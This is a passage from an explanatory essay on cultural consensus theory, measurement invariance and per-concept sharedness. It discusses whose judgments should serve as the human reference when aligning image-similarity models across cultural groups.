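If two people agree on 75 per cent of true-or-false questions, the product of their competences is 0.5. One product isn't enough to work out both competences, but three people form three pairs and so give three products. If these are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the competences must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The method then estimates the correct answers, giving more weight to people with higher competence.

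Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Their estimates of each student's competence, made without the answers, correlated at 0.93 with competence based on the students' real scores. The method also recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. It failed on a question about the star of the film *Spartacus* because it relies on consensus, and most students wrongly believed the star was someone called Burton.

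Researchers test the assumption of common answers with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying patterns, or factors, that explain who agrees with whom. If everyone shares one set of answers, everyone should be positively related to the first factor, and it should explain much more than the second. A common rule of thumb requires it to explain more than three times as much.

The method indicated that people in a Guatemalan town shared beliefs about which diseases were contagious, but not about which needed hot or cold remedies. People sorted 27 diseases in both ways. For contagion, which 24 people judged, the first factor explained 69 per cent of the variation and the second 8 per cent. For hot and cold remedies, the first two factors explained 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 of the 23 people were negatively related to the first. The other 12 did not share a single pattern among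 themselves, so the town had not split into two camps. Averaging the hot-cold answers would therefore have described a shared belief system that didn't exist.

The method would detect the conflict if it were applied to many triads like the cow example. Two members of group A agree 68 per cent of the time and two members of group B 58 per cent, but a member of A and a member of B agree only 38 per cent of the time. For two options, the formula converts these figures to 0.36, 0.16 and −0.24. The negative value means that members of different groups agree less often than they would by guessing, which can't happen if they share one set of answers.

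Researchers have to check the signs as well as the ratio, though. In this example, one factor would still explain nearly all the agreement, with A at one end and B at the other. The version Pothugunta and Lalor use drops the minus signs when calculating competence, so it would treat people with opposite answers as part of the consensus.

A set of triplets can pass the whole test even though the groups conflict on some of them. Suppose that in 80 of 100 triplets, 90 per cent of each group give the same answer, and the other 20 are like the cow example. Agreement between the groups, corrected for guessing, would then be 0.46. With equal numbers from each group, the first factor would be about ten times as large as the second. A designer could conclude that pooling was safe, even though the pooled answer would be wrong for group B on a fifth of the triplets. Romney and colleagues advise against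 relying too heavily on the inferred answer to any one question.

They also say that "preference" data need other kinds of models, and describe a version for similarity judgments from triads as future work. The theory suits questions that a culture treats as having a right answer, such as whether measles is contagious. Whether a cow goes with a chicken or with grass may be closer to a preference. If so, "competence" is a misleading name for agreement with the majority, because a person who picks the chicken doesn't lack knowledge.

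Anthropologists later studied similarity directly. In *Cultural universals*, Romney, Moore and Rusch (1997) compared one shared model with separate models for each language to see how well each approach explained English and Japanese speakers' judgments of how similar 15 emotion terms were. A designer could do the same with odd-one-out answers by checking whether separate models predict new answers from each group better than a shared one. Later versions of consensus theory allow for several sets of answers, and *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on one of these versions. Such methods could find groups from people's answers, without assuming that these groups follow national borders.

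### Measurement invariance and an American questionnaire

Psychologists ask a related question when they translate a questionnaire. They want to know whether it measures the same things in the same way in each population, a property called measurement invariance. They usually test it in three steps, each stricter than the last:

| Level | What has to be the same in every population |
|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which factor |
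| Metric | How strongly each question reflects its factor |
| Scalar | The typical answer to each question from people at the same level of the factor |

Researchers who establish only metric invariance can compare how factors relate to other variables in each population, but they can't compare the populations' average scores. For example, if Japanese respondents avoid the ends of a scale more than Americans do, that habit could produce a difference in averages.

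In *Cultural Variation in the Structure of Internal Representations*, Uchiyama (2026) tested a 36-item questionnaire about how people think. Answers from American students and Mechanical Turk workers had produced four factors: visual imagery, inner speech, picturing written words, and manipulating things in the mind. Uchiyama gave translations to people in China and Japan to see whether writing systems affect this four-factor structure. A Chinese character usually stands for a meaning as well as a sound, so readers of Chinese might connect written words and thought more closely than readers of an alphabet.

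| Sample | People | Fit of the American structure (above 0.95 recommended) | Correlations between the four factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 222 | 0.773 | 0.29 to 0.47 |
| China | 467 | 0.788 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Japan | 100 | 0.661 | 0.55 to 0.82 |

On this index, the American structure fitted all three samples poorly, and it fitted the American answers slightly worse than the Chinese ones. The samples passed the configural and metric tests but failed the scalar one. So although the Chinese respondents scored more than half a point higher than the Americans on a five-point scale for picturing written words, the true difference may be larger or smaller.

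The factors were often about twice as strongly correlated in China and Japan as in the United States, which is the clearest sign of a different structure. When Uchiyama looked for factors in the Chinese answers without assuming the American ones, he found three instead of four. One combined most of the questions about picturing written words with many of those about inner speech, which fits the hypothesis about writing systems. The Japanese sample was too small for the same analysis.

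These results don't establish that writing caused the difference. The three factors need testing on a new Chinese sample, and 12 of the 36 questions were dropped because they didn't fit well. The original researchers had also chosen the 36 questions from a pool of 81, partly because those questions separated the factors well in American answers. The same questions could easily separate the factors less well anywhere else, even if people there think in much the same way.

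The THINGS dimensions have a similar limit, as the memory study in China showed. To learn whether another population would produce different dimensions, a designer would need enough answers from that population to estimate its dimensions from scratch, as Uchiyama did with the Chinese questionnaires.

### Measuring agreement concept by concept

Tests of a whole questionnaire or dataset can miss disagreement about particular items. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, proposes measuring how far people share a representation separately for each concept. People write a short response to a word, such as the first three words that come to mind. A language program turns each response into a vector, and the distance between two people is:

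distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

A concept's sharedness is 1 minus the average distance between people's vectors, taken over all pairs. If the three pairs among three people have cosine similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the sharedness is 0.8.

Durstewitz applied the measure to 7,619 concepts, using 721,353 responses from an online word-association study. People agreed slightly more on concrete concepts than on abstract ones (r = 0.166). This slightly supports the idea that pooling people's responses into a human reference is safer for photographs of objects than for abstract ideas, but the correlation is far too weak to use as a rule.

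A sharedness score can be the same for two opposed groups as for a population in which everyone differs a little. Durstewitz tests whether a group differs by comparing the distances between its members and a reference population with the distances within that population. A designer could use this test to decide which concepts to pool across groups. If, for a given concept, people in group B are no further from people in group A than people in A are from one another, the designer has little reason to treat the groups separately.

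A small average distance doesn't mean that the variation is the same, however, because a group or a model can be close to everyone by staying near the middle. Durstewitz gave 25 sensitive concepts to Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. For 22 of the 25, the model's associations were on average closer to people's than people's were to each other, but the distances between its own responses varied much less than those between people.

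The measure itself depends on a human reference, because its developers trained the program that turns responses into vectors partly on human judgments of which sentences are similar. The program may therefore place two responses close together that another population would consider quite different. About 81 per cent of the people in the association study were native English speakers, and the study used words rather than pictures as prompts. Durstewitz presents the results as demonstrations of the method. For similarity data, comparing the odd-one-out answers themselves would be more direct, as in the cow example, where the agreement rates were 68, 58 and 38 per cent.

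### Aligning only on what groups share

A designer who knows where groups agree can train a model on those judgments alone. In the cow example, the groups agree that the cow is not the odd one out, so the designer could penalize the model for picking the cow but not for picking the chicken or the grass. More simply, the designer could drop every triplet on which the groups' majority answers differ.

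Using only the judgments that groups share avoids building one group's habits into the model at another's expense, and may still leave much to learn from. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports that English and Japanese ratings of many specific emotions, such as fear and amusement, correlated above 0.9. The correlation was 0.74 for how pleasant an experience was and about zero for how arousing it was. A designer could use the specific emotions as a common reference and leave out arousal.

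Researchers already discard items that groups understand differently. In a comparison of Turkish migrants and Dutch-speaking Belgians, *Cultural fit in emotion versus language* describes dropping 3 of 18 emotion terms. Two of them, "frustrated" and "calm", belonged with different emotions in the two groups. Dropping such terms makes sense if the aim is to compare people on a common scale. But a dataset built this way has no record of how the groups understand "calm", and a model's high score on it doesn't show whether the model can make the judgments that are hardest to get right.

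Leaving out a contested triplet doesn't make the model neutral either. The network will still give an answer based on its earlier training. If that training already favoured grouping by kind, group B would still get 30 per cent, without anyone having chosen that result.

The shared part also shrinks as the designer adds populations. If each new group disputed a random 5 per cent of the triplets still agreed on, about 60 per cent would remain after ten new groups. At some point the designer has to accept a weaker standard, such as agreement among most groups, and then the smallest groups are again the most likely to be overruled.

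### Naming the population, and tasks that need one answer

The remaining option is to keep the human reference and state whose judgements it reflects. A useful description would give the judges' countries and languages, how they were recruited, the exact question they were asked and the items they judged. It would also give the split of answers for each group, so that someone in group B could see the 30 per cent. Pothugunta and Lalor likewise favour local over global claims about language models and cultural values.

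Naming the population takes almost no effort for a new dataset, but it can be difficult for an old one, since the published description of the THINGS workers doesn't give their countries. It also leaves group B with the same model as before. The description can get lost, too, when other researchers download a trained network, adapt it and release their own version. Naming the population is therefore a minimum, which a designer can combine with any of the other options.

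For some tasks, separate models aren't practical because everyone needs the same answer. Two laboratories can't compare their measurements of image similarity if each uses a model fitted to its own country. An archive that files each photograph in one place needs a single system too. In the cow example, pooling and equal sampling both lead to grass, and so does maximizing the worse-off group's score if the model can't randomize its answers.

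The choice should depend on who will use the model, though, not on who supplied the judgments. If 70 per cent of the archive's visitors come from group B, then 55 per cent of all visitors would pick the chicken, and the cow should go with the grass. If visitors search the archive instead of browsing its shelves, the archive doesn't have to choose, because a search for things that go with a cow can return both.
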